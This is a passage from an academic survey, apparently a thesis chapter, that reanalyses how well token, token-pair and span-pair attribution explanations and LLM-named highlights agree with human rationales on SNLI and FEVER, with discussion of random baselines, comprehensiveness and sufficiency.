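Sun and colleagues extended the measurement to pairs in a study that first appeared as *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* (2024). They scored their nine extraction methods on SpanEx's examples, for both BERT and BART. Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, reprints the study with only light reformatting.

The first table gives agreement at the interaction level. All the scores are MAP in percent.

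| Dataset and model | Unit | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Span pairs | 30.18 | 57.40 | 39.40 | 33.82 |
| | Token pairs | 29.02 | 37.02 | 35.06 | 23.42 |
| SNLI, BART | Span pairs | 37.36 | 47.33 | 34.18 | 28.25 |
| | Token pairs | 32.36 | 35.17 | 33.06 | 13.80 |
| FEVER, BERT | Span pairs | 19.92 | 28.12 | 27.45 | 19.33 |
| | Token pairs | 3.96 | 10.27 | 21.30 | 10.23 |
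| FEVER, BART | Span pairs | 22.86 | 20.66 | 18.72 | 16.76 |
| | Token pairs | 4.71 | 2.64 | 10.54 | 8.64 |

The second gives agreement at the token level.

| Dataset and model | Unit | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Span pairs | 75.63 | 78.26 | 76.52 | 76.96 |
| | Token pairs | 74.89 | 79.60 | 73.19 | 74.96 |
| | Tokens | 75.54 | 77.62 | 70.74 | 76.33 |
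| SNLI, BART | Span pairs | 80.16 | 76.28 | 82.76 | 70.04 |
| | Token pairs | 84.90 | 75.92 | 86.06 | 75.32 |
| | Tokens | 65.74 | 73.71 | 70.44 | 73.34 |
| FEVER, BERT | Span pairs | 66.95 | 68.71 | 72.24 | 67.50 |
| | Token pairs | 66.90 | 67.29 | 70.50 | 65.86 |
| | Tokens | 58.07 | 56.88 | 61.07 | 63.10 |
| FEVER, BART | Span pairs | 68.77 | 65.33 | 70.22 | 69.51 |
| | Token pairs | 67.01 | 63.40 | 70.98 | 68.11 |
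| | Tokens | 59.43 | 52.15 | 57.56 | 60.93 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs agree with human pairs better than token pairs do, which they attribute to the greater coherence of phrases. They also find that, at the token level, explanations made of pairs agree with people better than single tokens do. Finally, they conclude that connecting the right words is harder than finding them, because the best span pairs on SNLI with BERT score 78.26 by token but only 57.40 by pair. They mention that single tokens often score below random, but otherwise compare raw scores. The counts and margins below are calculated from their published tables.

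### Span pairs and token pairs against chance

Span pairs have higher raw scores than token pairs at the interaction level in all 12 comparisons. But random span pairs also score 8 to 14 points higher than random token pairs, for both models on both datasets. Random pairs connect phrases without regard to meaning, so coherence can't fully explain the higher scores.

Subtracting each unit's own random score leaves span pairs ahead in 6 of the 12 comparisons, and the two datasets give opposite results.

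| Dataset | Average margin, span pairs | Average margin, token pairs | Span pairs have the larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.9 | 15.0 | 1 of 6 |
| FEVER | 4.9 | −0.5 | 5 of 6 |

Token pairs have a lower baseline and therefore more room for improvement, which favours them in this comparison. Rescaling the scores corrects for this but changes the result in only one case, leaving span pairs ahead in 7 of 12.

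On SNLI, span pairs stay ahead of token pairs only when both come from BERT's attention weights. The span pairs score 57.40, which is 23.6 points above random and the largest such margin in either table. The token pairs are 13.6 points above random.

Because the method builds span pairs from token pairs, these margins also give a rough idea of the clustering step's effect. With Shapley values for BERT on SNLI, the token pairs are 5.6 points above random, but the span pairs built from them are 3.6 points below, so clustering seems to have lost the agreement in the token scores. The reverse happens on FEVER with BART, where Shapley token pairs are 3.9 points below random and the span pairs are 6.1 points above.

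Random span pairs most likely score higher because of the format of the human pairs they are compared with. Sun and colleagues apparently score each kind of pair against human pairs of the same kind, and the human span pairs consist of long phrases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues showed the annotators each sentence's grammatical structure as a guide to where phrases begin and end. If the scoring gives any credit for partial overlap, a few long phrases in one text linked to a few long phrases in the other are easier to match than single words. This would raise the scores of both random and extracted span pairs.

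Sun and colleagues also report that both token pairs and span pairs agree least with people when they come from Shapley values. In the interaction-level table, this is true in all four rows for BERT but in only one of four for BART. On FEVER, BART's span pairs agree most with people when they come from Shapley values.

### The right words, and the right links between them

Single tokens score below random in 10 of 12 cases. The two exceptions are attention weights on SNLI, which exceed random by 1.3 and 0.4 points. At the token level, span pairs exceed their random score in 7 of 12 cases, and token pairs exceed theirs in 8.

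Six of those 15 successes come from BART on SNLI, where the margins reach 12.7 points. Across the other three combinations of model and dataset, the average margin is 0.1 points for span pairs and 0.8 for token pairs. A token-level score of 78.26 is weak evidence of close agreement with people, because it is only 1.3 points above the 76.96 that random span pairs get.

The second conclusion, that pairs score higher than single tokens, is better supported. After subtracting the random scores, span pairs still score higher than single tokens in 11 of 12 cases, and token pairs do so in all 12. In many of these cases, though, the pairs score higher only because single tokens are further below chance.

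The third conclusion, about the difficulty of pairing, loses most of its support, because the tables give no clear sign that the methods are better at finding words than at linking them. In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the span pairs score 1.3 points above random at the token level and 23.6 points above random at the interaction level. Across both kinds of pair, the margin over random is larger at the interaction level in 16 of 24 cases. This is partly because the token-level baselines are high and leave little room for improvement, but even after rescaling, the interaction-level margin is larger in 13 of 24 cases.

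Small margins mean little here because the random scores vary considerably. On the same SNLI examples, random span pairs score 76.96 by token in the BERT comparison and 70.04 in the BART comparison. Random token pairs score 23.42 and 13.80, respectively, at the interaction level. With thousands of examples, chance in the random sampling is very unlikely to explain these differences.

Some of the variation may come from the study's baseline, which uses as many random items as the three techniques return span pairs on average. A technique that returns more than that can recover more of the reference and beat the baseline without ranking anything better. List length doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two models, however. Sun and colleagues report the maximum possible entropy of the importance scores, which is the logarithm of the number of items. On SNLI, it implies a typical list of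 about 14 span pairs for BERT and 16 for BART, and the longer lists should have given BART the higher baseline. The two models also split words into tokens differently, which may account for part of the gap.

### Which words count as correct

Sun and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether they scored SNLI tokens against e-SNLI or SpanEx. The introductory page of their code repository lists a script for measuring agreement and a folder of reference annotations, but does not specify which reference they used for SNLI tokens.

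Judging by the scores for random tokens, the reference in Sun and colleagues' study was almost certainly SpanEx, unless the code departs from the published formula. Random tokens scored 76.33 with BERT and 73.34 with BART in that study. A random ranking of a 25-token example would score 75 only if about 18 of the tokens were in the reference. Against e-SNLI's highlights, Atanasova and colleagues obtained 29.7 for random scores, and the chance formula gives about 28 for an example of average length. *Reading Why* (2026) describes e-SNLI's annotators as highlighting about one word in three, with a median of 23 tokens per test pair, but even at that density a random ranking would score only about 43.

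SpanEx is densely annotated. On SNLI, its three annotators together made between 2.2 and 3.4 distinct high-level links per example, depending on how strictly near-duplicates are merged. An average link covers about seven tokens, so the links cover 16 to 25 tokens per example before allowing for overlaps, and the texts are only about that long. Entailed pairs add to the density because SpanEx's rules require every word of the hypothesis to be linked.

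When the human reference marks most tokens as correct, token-level scores can hardly separate good explanations from bad ones, because almost any list of words from the two sentences will match it fairly well. If 18 of 25 tokens are correct, a random ranking scores 75, and a method that ranks all seven incorrect tokens first still scores 52.

The below-chance scores for single tokens are more surprising, since an uninformative method should score at the baseline. A method scores lower only if it tends to pick words that annotators left out. Neutral examples could produce this pattern, because SpanEx's low-level links omit details that appear only in the hypothesis, such as the dog that the two women are running from. If a model labels that pair correctly because of "dog", an explanation that ranks the word first would lose points. Neutral examples make up 33% of SpanEx's SNLI part and 40%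 of its FEVER part. Separate scores for them would be a simple test of this idea, but the published averages combine all three labels.

The methods may also favour tokens that nobody would mark. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared the four highest-ranked tokens from each of six methods on e-SNLI. For integrated gradients and two related methods, roughly one in ten of these tokens was a punctuation mark. Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model used full stops as a clue, since nearly every example has one at the end of each sentence. They suggest that such methods may locate the rough area of an important word instead of the word itself.

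How gradients are reduced to one score per token could also matter. Sun and colleagues don't specify how they did this for integrated gradients. If they summed the components with their signs, as is common, their method was similar to the averaging that lowered Atanasova and colleagues' result by 27 points. But this can't explain why Shapley values, which don't use gradients, are also below random in all four single-token rows.

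### Why FEVER scores are lower

The best interaction-level score, which measures agreement on token pairs, is 57.40 on SNLI and 28.12 on FEVER. Chance accounts for some of the difference. FEVER's evidence is usually longer than an SNLI caption, and longer texts lower the chance score much more for pairs than for tokens. With BERT, the random score falls from 23.42 on SNLI to 10.23 on FEVER for token pairs, but only from 74.96 to 65.86 for single tokens.

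The margins over random also shrink, so the methods do agree less with people on FEVER. The drop is largest for token pairs, whose average margin falls from 15 points to slightly below zero. The longer text may be a cause here too, since Sun and colleagues suggest that explanation techniques have more trouble with long inputs. The results on Atanasova and colleagues' film reviews, which average 835 tokens, also fit this explanation, although classifying a review is a different task.

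SpanEx's annotations of FEVER offer another explanation. Most of the low-level links join identical words, so a method that ignores repeated words and looks only for the opposition that refutes a claim will miss most of the reference annotations. A name in the claim can also have several correct partners in the evidence, and a method has to rank all of them highly to score well. Clustering may help with names, because tokens strongly linked to the same name tend to end up in one group, and the method can then pair the claim's mention with each of the others. That would fit the better scores for span pairs on FEVER, but nobody has tested it directly.

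On FEVER, the pair format also gives an advantage that has little to do with the model. At the token level, random span pairs and random token pairs outscore random single tokens by 3 to 9 points. On SNLI, the differences are smaller and go in both directions. This is probably because a FEVER claim is short and mostly covered by links, while much of the evidence is not. Every pair includes at least one token from the claim, but random single tokens come mainly from the evidence. With BART on FEVER, span pairs beat single tokens by 11.7 points on average, and random span pairs beat random single tokens by 8.6.

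### Agreement on phrases instead of words

Kamp and colleagues asked whether explanation methods disagree less when phrases are compared instead of tokens. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a program that divides sentences into short grammatical phrases. An average e-SNLI example had 24.4 tokens in 15.3 phrases. A phrase counted as chosen if the method picked any token in it.

The agreement measure scores a token 1 if both methods choose it and 0.5 if only one does, then averages over the tokens that at least one method chose. It ranges from 0.5 to 1 and equals (1 + IoU) / 2. Average agreement between methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases, which corresponds to IoUs of 0.22 and 0.38.

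Two explanation methods can select different words from the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". A plain gradient method selected the noun in 99% of them. In almost half of those cases, a method that multiplies the gradient by the input selected the determiner. Scoring by token counts these cases as complete disagreement, even though both methods selected the same phrase.

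In Kamp and colleagues' results, agreement is only about 0.03 above chance for both tokens and phrases when chance is estimated by shuffling each method's own scores. This baseline keeps the distribution of the scores and averages 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Integrated gradients do no better than their own shuffled scores, but counting only positive scores when choosing the tokens lifted every method above its baseline. Kamp and colleagues also report lower baselines of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, which make phrases seem to gain more over chance (0.12 against 0.07). Those baselines assume that each method picks four tokens. In the comparison itself, the number varied with the distribution of each method's scores and averaged between 4.5 and 7.3, which makes accidental overlap more common.

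Agreement between the methods and the human highlights stayed about the same whether Kamp and colleagues compared tokens or phrases. If the methods had usually selected the wrong word in the right phrase, the phrase-level scores should have risen. Kamp and colleagues suggest that methods and people select words from different parts of the sentence. In that case, grouping a method's words into phrases will not by itself bring its explanations closer to human ones.

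## Highlights that language models name themselves

A researcher can also ask a large language model which words support its answer. The reply is generated text, so this works even for commercial models whose developers do not release the weights that gradient methods need. But unlike an importance score, which is computed from the output it explains, the list of words need not reflect the computation that produced the label. The model may instead generate the reasons that people usually give, so its list can be plausible without being faithful.

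Only one study, from 2024, has published token F1 scores on both SNLI and FEVER for the words that language models select when prompted. Later work covers either e-SNLI alone or fact-checking datasets other than FEVER.

### From a prompt to marked tokens

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave each model the two texts and the correct label. They asked for the most important words, separated by vertical bars, and nothing else. In a second version, they asked for the same number of words as the annotators had marked. For FEVER, they asked only for words from the evidence.

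When the prompt gives the correct label, the words the model lists can be compared with the human rationale, but they may not explain the model's own prediction. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle avoided this problem on film reviews and news articles by having the model classify the text first and asking for the supporting words only if the answer was right. For Climate-FEVER, they asked for the words first and then the verdict on the claim.

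A program must then locate the model's choices in the input. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, distinguish three output formats:

- **Tagging:** the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the chosen parts.
- **Indexing:** the model gives the positions where each chosen part starts and ends.
- **Matching:** the model lists the chosen words, and a program searches for them in the input.

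The formats were tested on four tasks, none of which was natural language inference. When Llama-3.3-70B had to find names in a text, its F1 was 82.8 with tagging and 81.7 with matching, but only 27.7 when it had to give character positions. Language models count characters poorly. Inserting the positions into the input raised the score to 70.0.

The words that Fayyaz and colleagues' models list must be matched to the input, which fails if the model changes the text. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, the input had "Saint - Gaudens" and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". FEVER's evidence contains similar spacing, as in "Lincoln – Douglas Debates". Dropping unmatched words inflates the model's precision, while counting them as errors penalises it for tidying the spelling. Semin and colleagues instead restrict the model, while it writes a highlight, to tokens that continue a passage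 of the input. On a grammar-correction task, this raised a Mistral model's F1 from 15.5 to 23.0.

Repeated words are ambiguous. If a model lists "Two" in the running example, the word could come from the premise, the hypothesis or both. Marking both would lower precision on neutral pairs, where e-SNLI's annotators could mark only the hypothesis. Semin and colleagues prompted models to specify the occurrence, which raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 48.5 to 86.5 on an artificial search task designed to contain repetitions. For SNLI, asking for a separate list for each sentence would probably remove most of the ambiguity.

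Models also return phrases when asked for words. In one example, there are five children in the premise and ten in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "Five" and "ten", and Mistral-7B returned "Five children" and "ten children". Comparing whole entries gives a score of zero, while splitting the phrases into words gives full recall and 50% precision.

### Sets without a ranking

The words a language model names are usually unranked, since their order may just follow the text. Token F1, IoU and kappa need only the set of words, but average precision (AP) is higher when correct words come first. If a scorer adds all the named words in one step and no others, AP equals precision times recall. The F1 scores below are therefore not comparable with the mean AP (MAP) scores for Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients.

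After a model had named its words, Brandl and Eberle masked them and ranked first those whose masking most reduced the model's preference for the correct answer. An average precision (AP) score based on that ranking would partly measure the effect of masking, which is not part of the model's output. Researchers could instead ask the model to rank the words.

### Scores on e-SNLI and FEVER

Fayyaz and colleagues scored 300 test examples from each dataset. They compared the words that models named when prompted with the words selected by three attribution techniques, including input × gradient. For the three open-weight models, they repeated the test after fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled examples. The table shows token F1 in percent, before and after fine-tuning. The attribution techniques selected as many words as the annotators had marked, and the prompts instructed the models to name that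 same number.

| Model | e-SNLI, prompted | e-SNLI, input × gradient | FEVER, prompted | FEVER, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 → 35.3 | 40.5 → 42.7 | 26.2 → 26.5 | 36.4 → 39.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 → 44.3 | 35.4 → 46.4 | 20.9 → 20.4 | 31.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.1 → 30.0 | 44.6 → 49.2 | 28.8 → 32.6 | 35.3 → 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.1 | – | 34.3 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5 | – | 43.2 | – |
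| Random words | 26.5 | 26.5 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

On e-SNLI, the words each model named when prompted matched the human highlights better than random words did. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 52.5, far below the score of about 80 that people reach against the same highlights.

On FEVER, the words that open-weight models named when prompted scored below randomly selected words, both before and after fine-tuning. This may be partly because random selection always returns the right number of words from the evidence, whereas the models sometimes returned the wrong number or words that were not in the evidence. GPT-4 Turbo's score on FEVER rose from 29.5 when it chose the number of words itself to 43.2 when the prompt specified it, while its score on e-SNLI rose only from 51.4 to 52.5. The reference rationales for FEVER, from DeYoung and colleagues, mark whole sentences, so a short list of important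 words has low recall even if every word is well chosen.

Before fine-tuning, the open-weight models classified only 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI examples correctly, about chance for three labels. Fine-tuning made them much more accurate and raised the agreement of input × gradient with human rationales in all six cases. For all three models on e-SNLI, however, it lowered the agreement of the words they named when prompted. Fine-tuning taught the models to predict labels, and input × gradient explains those predictions. Naming words is a separate task, and the training may have made the models worse at following instructions for it.

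Fayyaz and colleagues also masked the selected words and counted how often the model's label changed. Before fine-tuning, this test was uninformative because Mistral and Llama-2 hardly ever changed their answers on either dataset, even with every word masked. After fine-tuning, masking the words the models named when prompted changed 16% to 33% of the labels on e-SNLI, while masking random words changed 27% to 28%. Masking the words selected by input × gradient changed 41% to 46%, and masking the words annotators had marked changed 50% to 51%. For Mistral and Llama-3, the words they named affected the prediction less than random words did.

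The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. Much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the study's scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Later work on inference and fact-checking

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) obtained highlights indirectly, by asking each of ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to make the smallest edit to an e-SNLI text that would change its own prediction. They measured precision as the share of edits that fell on words annotators had marked.

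With the plain prompt, precision ranged from 0.24 for the smallest Llama model to 0.50. The study has no chance baseline, but as a rough guide, Fayyaz and colleagues' 26.5% for random words suggests that the smallest model did no better than chance. Among the Qwen models, precision stopped rising at 7 billion parameters (0.50, against 0.49 at 72 billion), but the 72-billion model was better at changing its own prediction, succeeding in 94% of cases against 80%. e-SNLI's incomplete highlights could explain this discrepancy.

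In another version, the models first listed the words behind their prediction and then edited only those. Precision rose for nine of the ten models. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look more human but less faithful. On e-SNLI, faithfulness fell in only one of two comparisons. The edits changed the prediction in 67% of cases on average, compared with 68% when the models could see their earlier classification in the conversation and 66% with the plain prompt. Their printed e-SNLI example also has the entailment backwards, since it treats a dog chasing a ball as following from an animal running outside. If the experiment used the same order, the models were judging a different relation from the one annotators had justified.

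The wording of a prompt affects how much text a model marks. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) created training data from several datasets, including e-SNLI and FEVER, by giving Qwen2.5-32B the correct label and asking it to highlight passages of the premise. The highlights cover 61% of the average e-SNLI premise, or about eight words, whereas a typical human rationale has around four tokens across both sentences. That length alone would give the highlights low precision against e-SNLI. They also annotated 100 examples from ANLI, a harder inference dataset, and found an average IoU of 69% between the model's highlights and their own. This figure may be slightly optimistic because they used the same examples to choose among 15 models and 20 prompts.

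Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with Cohen's kappa instead of F1 to correct for chance. On Climate-FEVER, Gemma3-12B reached 0.24, and Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B scored between 0.12 and 0.18. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.36. The comparison favours the models because it includes only evidence they classified correctly and uses the annotators' combined judgement as the reference. On short film reviews, the models mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Clear emotional words such as "funny" and "dull" are easier to agree on than the parts of a text that bear on a climate claim.

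On the reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle also found that masking the words a model had named reduced its preference for the correct answer faster than masking the words that attribution techniques ranked highest. This seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues, but the drop was steepest when Brandl and Eberle used the ordering described above, masking the words with the largest measured effect first, and much less pronounced when they masked the same words in random order.

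In Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová's *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025), some models agreed with an annotator better than the annotators agreed with each other. The study used 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each paired with a text that two people annotated. The annotators' F1 with each other was 48, while DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-14B reached 55 and 56 against one of the two sets of annotations. Jarolím and colleagues matched each span to at most one span in the other set and averaged the F1 of the matched pairs, so leaving out a span did not lower the score. They also excluded invalid outputs, mostly ones with spans that did not appear in the text. One model produced invalid outputs for 61.8% of the examples. If these were concentrated in difficult texts, the remaining scores are too high.

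### Tokens and sentences as aids to prediction

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations by their usefulness instead of their agreement with people. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without seeing an explanation of the first answer.

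Some explanations came from an attribution method that alters the input and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth put its highest-ranked token or sentence into a fixed template, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a given sentence. Other explanations came from the models themselves. The table gives the percentage-point change in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 question pairs.

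| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top token, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-ranked text, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own reason, given after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

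Sentences helped far more than tokens, even when the explanation contained three tokens instead of one. But a sentence contains many more words, and Hong and Roth, unlike Sun and colleagues, did not equalise the amount of text. The unit alone also cannot explain the results, because adding the top token to the top sentence reduced the benefit for every model. GPT-5-mini seems to have been sensitive to the format as well as the information.

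The step-by-step reasoning helped partly by giving GPT-5-mini information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but also those of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

The study is only indirect evidence about granularity for highlights on SNLI and FEVER. It has no human rationales, so it doesn't measure agreement. It also compares single tokens with whole sentences and leaves out phrases, the units that SpanEx's annotators linked.

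### Prompting for linked phrases

No published study appears to have scored prompted span pairs against SpanEx. Ray Choudhury and colleagues studied models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, and left models that generate text word by word for future work. Sun's thesis tests a baseline in which a language model must find the linked spans itself, but on two other fact-checking datasets, HealthVer and Druid.

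Such a test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could prompt the model to give each pair as one phrase from the premise and one from the hypothesis, which would also settle most questions about repeated words. They could ask for the type of relation too, which clustering cannot supply. The output would be an unranked set, so the natural score would be F1 over pairs, with partial credit when phrase boundaries differ.

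## Agreement compared with faithfulness and usefulness for prediction

A highlight can match the words an annotator marked without containing the words the model used. To find out which words the model used, researchers usually change the input and run the model again, which requires no human rationale. They can also test a highlight's usefulness by checking whether it helps a second model predict the first model's labels. Explanations that do well on these tests do not always agree best with human rationales.

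### Removing the highlighted words and keeping only them

Comprehensiveness measures how much a prediction changes when the highlighted text is removed. Sufficiency measures how well the highlighted text supports the prediction by itself. DeYoung and colleagues define both in terms of p, the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

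sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here x is the whole input and r is the highlighted part. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score, because the model should lose little confidence when it is given only r.

Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in the running example, where "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking". Removing "women" and "men" lowers the probability only to 0.6, because "running" still opposes "walking". Keeping only "women" and "men" gives 0.8 (all figures are invented). The highlight "women" and "men" has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.1. It gives one complete reason for the label but omits the contrast between "running" and "walking".

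Sun and colleagues use a coarser version that records only whether the predicted label f changes:

comprehensiveness = 1 if f(x without r) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

sufficiency = 1 if f(r alone) = f(x), and 0 otherwise

They average these values over several cut-offs and all examples, and higher scores are better on both measures. In the example, the comprehensiveness of "women" and "men" is now zero because contradiction is still the most likely label at 0.6. As with agreement, they use the same number of tokens for each kind of explanation, here up to the number in the top three span pairs. They replace hidden tokens with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word.

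Both measures use inputs unlike the text the model was trained on. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) describes this shift as a major concern, since the model's output may change merely because the input is unfamiliar. The problem is probably worse for sufficiency, which hides most of the text.

### Why phrases can be sufficient but not comprehensive

Across two models, two datasets and three techniques, Sun and colleagues found single tokens most comprehensive in 7 of 12 cases, token pairs in the other 5, and span pairs in none. But on sufficiency, span pairs led in 7 cases and single tokens in only 3. Since span pairs also agreed with annotators better than single tokens did, Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement.

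They attribute this to words in a phrase that make it coherent to a reader but don't contribute to the prediction. When every explanation is allowed to remove the same number of tokens, each such word takes the place of one that the model uses. The table shows what happens in the running example with four tokens.

| Explanation | Text left after removal | Text kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| "women"; "men"; "running"; "walking" | "Two are" / "Two are" | "women running" / "men walking" |
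| "Two women" with "Two men" | "are running" / "are walking" | "Two women" / "Two men" |

Removing the four single tokens leaves no contradiction, but removing the span pair leaves the opposition between running and walking, so a good model should keep its label. Each explanation, kept alone, contains at least one complete reason. A span pair can therefore be sufficient without being comprehensive when a label has more than one reason. Sun and colleagues note that this may be acceptable to users, who tend to prefer simple explanations with few causes.

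Span pairs may also have higher sufficiency because they look more like ordinary text. The model may handle a phrase such as "Two women" better than scattered words between mask tokens, whether or not the phrase mattered to the original prediction. On FEVER, span pairs and token pairs often failed to beat random selections on sufficiency, while single tokens beat them consistently. Sun and colleagues also report sufficiency inconsistently. Their formula counts unchanged labels, which makes high scores good, but they state in their chart captions that lower is better. The count of 7 cases is correct only if they treated higher scores as better when reading the charts.

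Ray Choudhury and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they introduced the clustering method. Compared with random phrases, the top three span pairs preserved the model's predictions better when kept alone, but removing them had less effect. They concluded that such explanations are often sufficient but not always comprehensive.

Comprehensiveness and agreement don't always conflict. DeYoung and colleagues compared three techniques for scoring single tokens, and the same technique was best on every measure for both e-SNLI and FEVER. In the table, agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. The other two columns use the probability-based definitions, averaged over five cut-offs.

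| Dataset | Technique | Agreement (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| FEVER | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
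| | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On the benchmark's other five datasets, attention agreed best with annotators and was the least comprehensive of the three. Whether agreement and comprehensiveness conflict therefore depends on the task and the techniques. Even in Sun and colleagues' results, token pairs were more comprehensive than single tokens in at least five cases, and they agreed better with people in all twelve once random scores are subtracted. The trade-off is clearest when single tokens are compared with span pairs.

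### Human rationales tried on models

Researchers can also run these tests on the human rationales. If removing the words that annotators marked has little effect on a model's prediction, an explanation that matches those words is unlikely to be faithful to the model.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues did this with the linked phrases in SpanEx and six models of the BERT family. They compared the human links with two baselines. The first paired a random phrase from one text with a random phrase from the other. The second kept one phrase from a human link and paired it with a random phrase from the other text, to check whether the model used the relation or just one side of it. They divided the scores by the number of tokens removed, because longer deletions have larger effects.

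Among short, low-level links, those with the relation that should decide the label, such as antonyms for contradictions, affected the models' predictions more than random pairs did for every label on both datasets. They also had more effect than half-random pairs, except for entailment on SNLI. Comprehensiveness may be the wrong test for entailment. Removing "women" and "people" from "Two women are running" and "Two people are moving" leaves "Two are running", which still entails "Two are moving". Removing "women" and "moving" instead leaves "Two are running" and "Two people are", so the premise no longer mentions people but the hypothesis does. So even if a model reasons as the annotators did, removing a mismatched pair can break an entailment that removing a matched pair preserves.

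Long, high-level links gave similar results for contradictory and neutral pairs on SNLI. On FEVER, the baselines mostly had more effect than the relevant human links. Ray Choudhury and colleagues attribute this result to extraneous words in the long spans. Here too, a complete phrase includes words the model doesn't need.

The models also depended more on links that several annotators made than on links that only one made. Ray Choudhury and colleagues infer that the models have the same inductive biases as people, meaning they favour the same kinds of pattern. A simpler reading is that some relations are more obvious or decisive than others, so both annotators and models are likely to use them. In either case, the result supports scoring explanations with more weight on links that several annotators made.

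In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested human rationales from six datasets on four kinds of model and found that the rationales did not necessarily have high sufficiency or comprehensiveness. They reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is best. With RoBERTa, their most accurate model, e-SNLI's rationales had a sufficiency of 0.77. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 across the six datasets, with e-SNLI highest.

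Carton and colleagues give the example of the FEVER claim that 1997 was the year *No Way Out* was released. The rationale includes the album's release date but omits the sentence that names the album. Its comprehensiveness was 0.224 and its sufficiency was 0.005, which means the model lost nearly all its confidence when given only the rationale. They attribute this to the annotation, which left out needed information. A person who has read the claim can guess which album the rationale is about, but the model apparently could not.

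In an e-SNLI example, a man sits on a couch in the premise and lies down in the hypothesis. The annotator marked the two verbs. Removing them reduced the model's confidence by 0.999, but the verbs alone had a sufficiency of only 0.002. Carton and colleagues call this a failure of the measure, because the rationale is good and the model hadn't learned to label a pair from those two words alone.

They also found that e-SNLI's marked words tend to depend on one another. When they randomly dropped words from a rationale, its sufficiency fell quickly but its comprehensiveness fell slowly, as one would expect if the reason is a relation between words. In the running example, after removing both "women" and "men", putting "women" back doesn't restore the opposition.

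Raw scores can also reflect a model's default answer. On FEVER, removing the evidence affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the loss of confidence when the model sees no text at all:

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(no text)]

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.70 and "refutes" 0.30 when it sees no text, and gives its answer a probability of 0.95 when it sees the full text. If removing the evidence lowers the probability of "supports" to 0.75, comprehensiveness is 0.20. If it lowers the probability of "refutes" to 0.43, comprehensiveness is 0.52. After normalising, both scores are 0.80. Normalising also evened out the two labels in the actual data, so the difference in raw scores came from the model's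 bias towards "supports", not from better rationales for "refutes".

A drop in confidence doesn't always lead to a wrong label, so Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured a BERT model's accuracy when given only the human rationale. The table gives the results in percent.

| Dataset | Full text | Human rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 |

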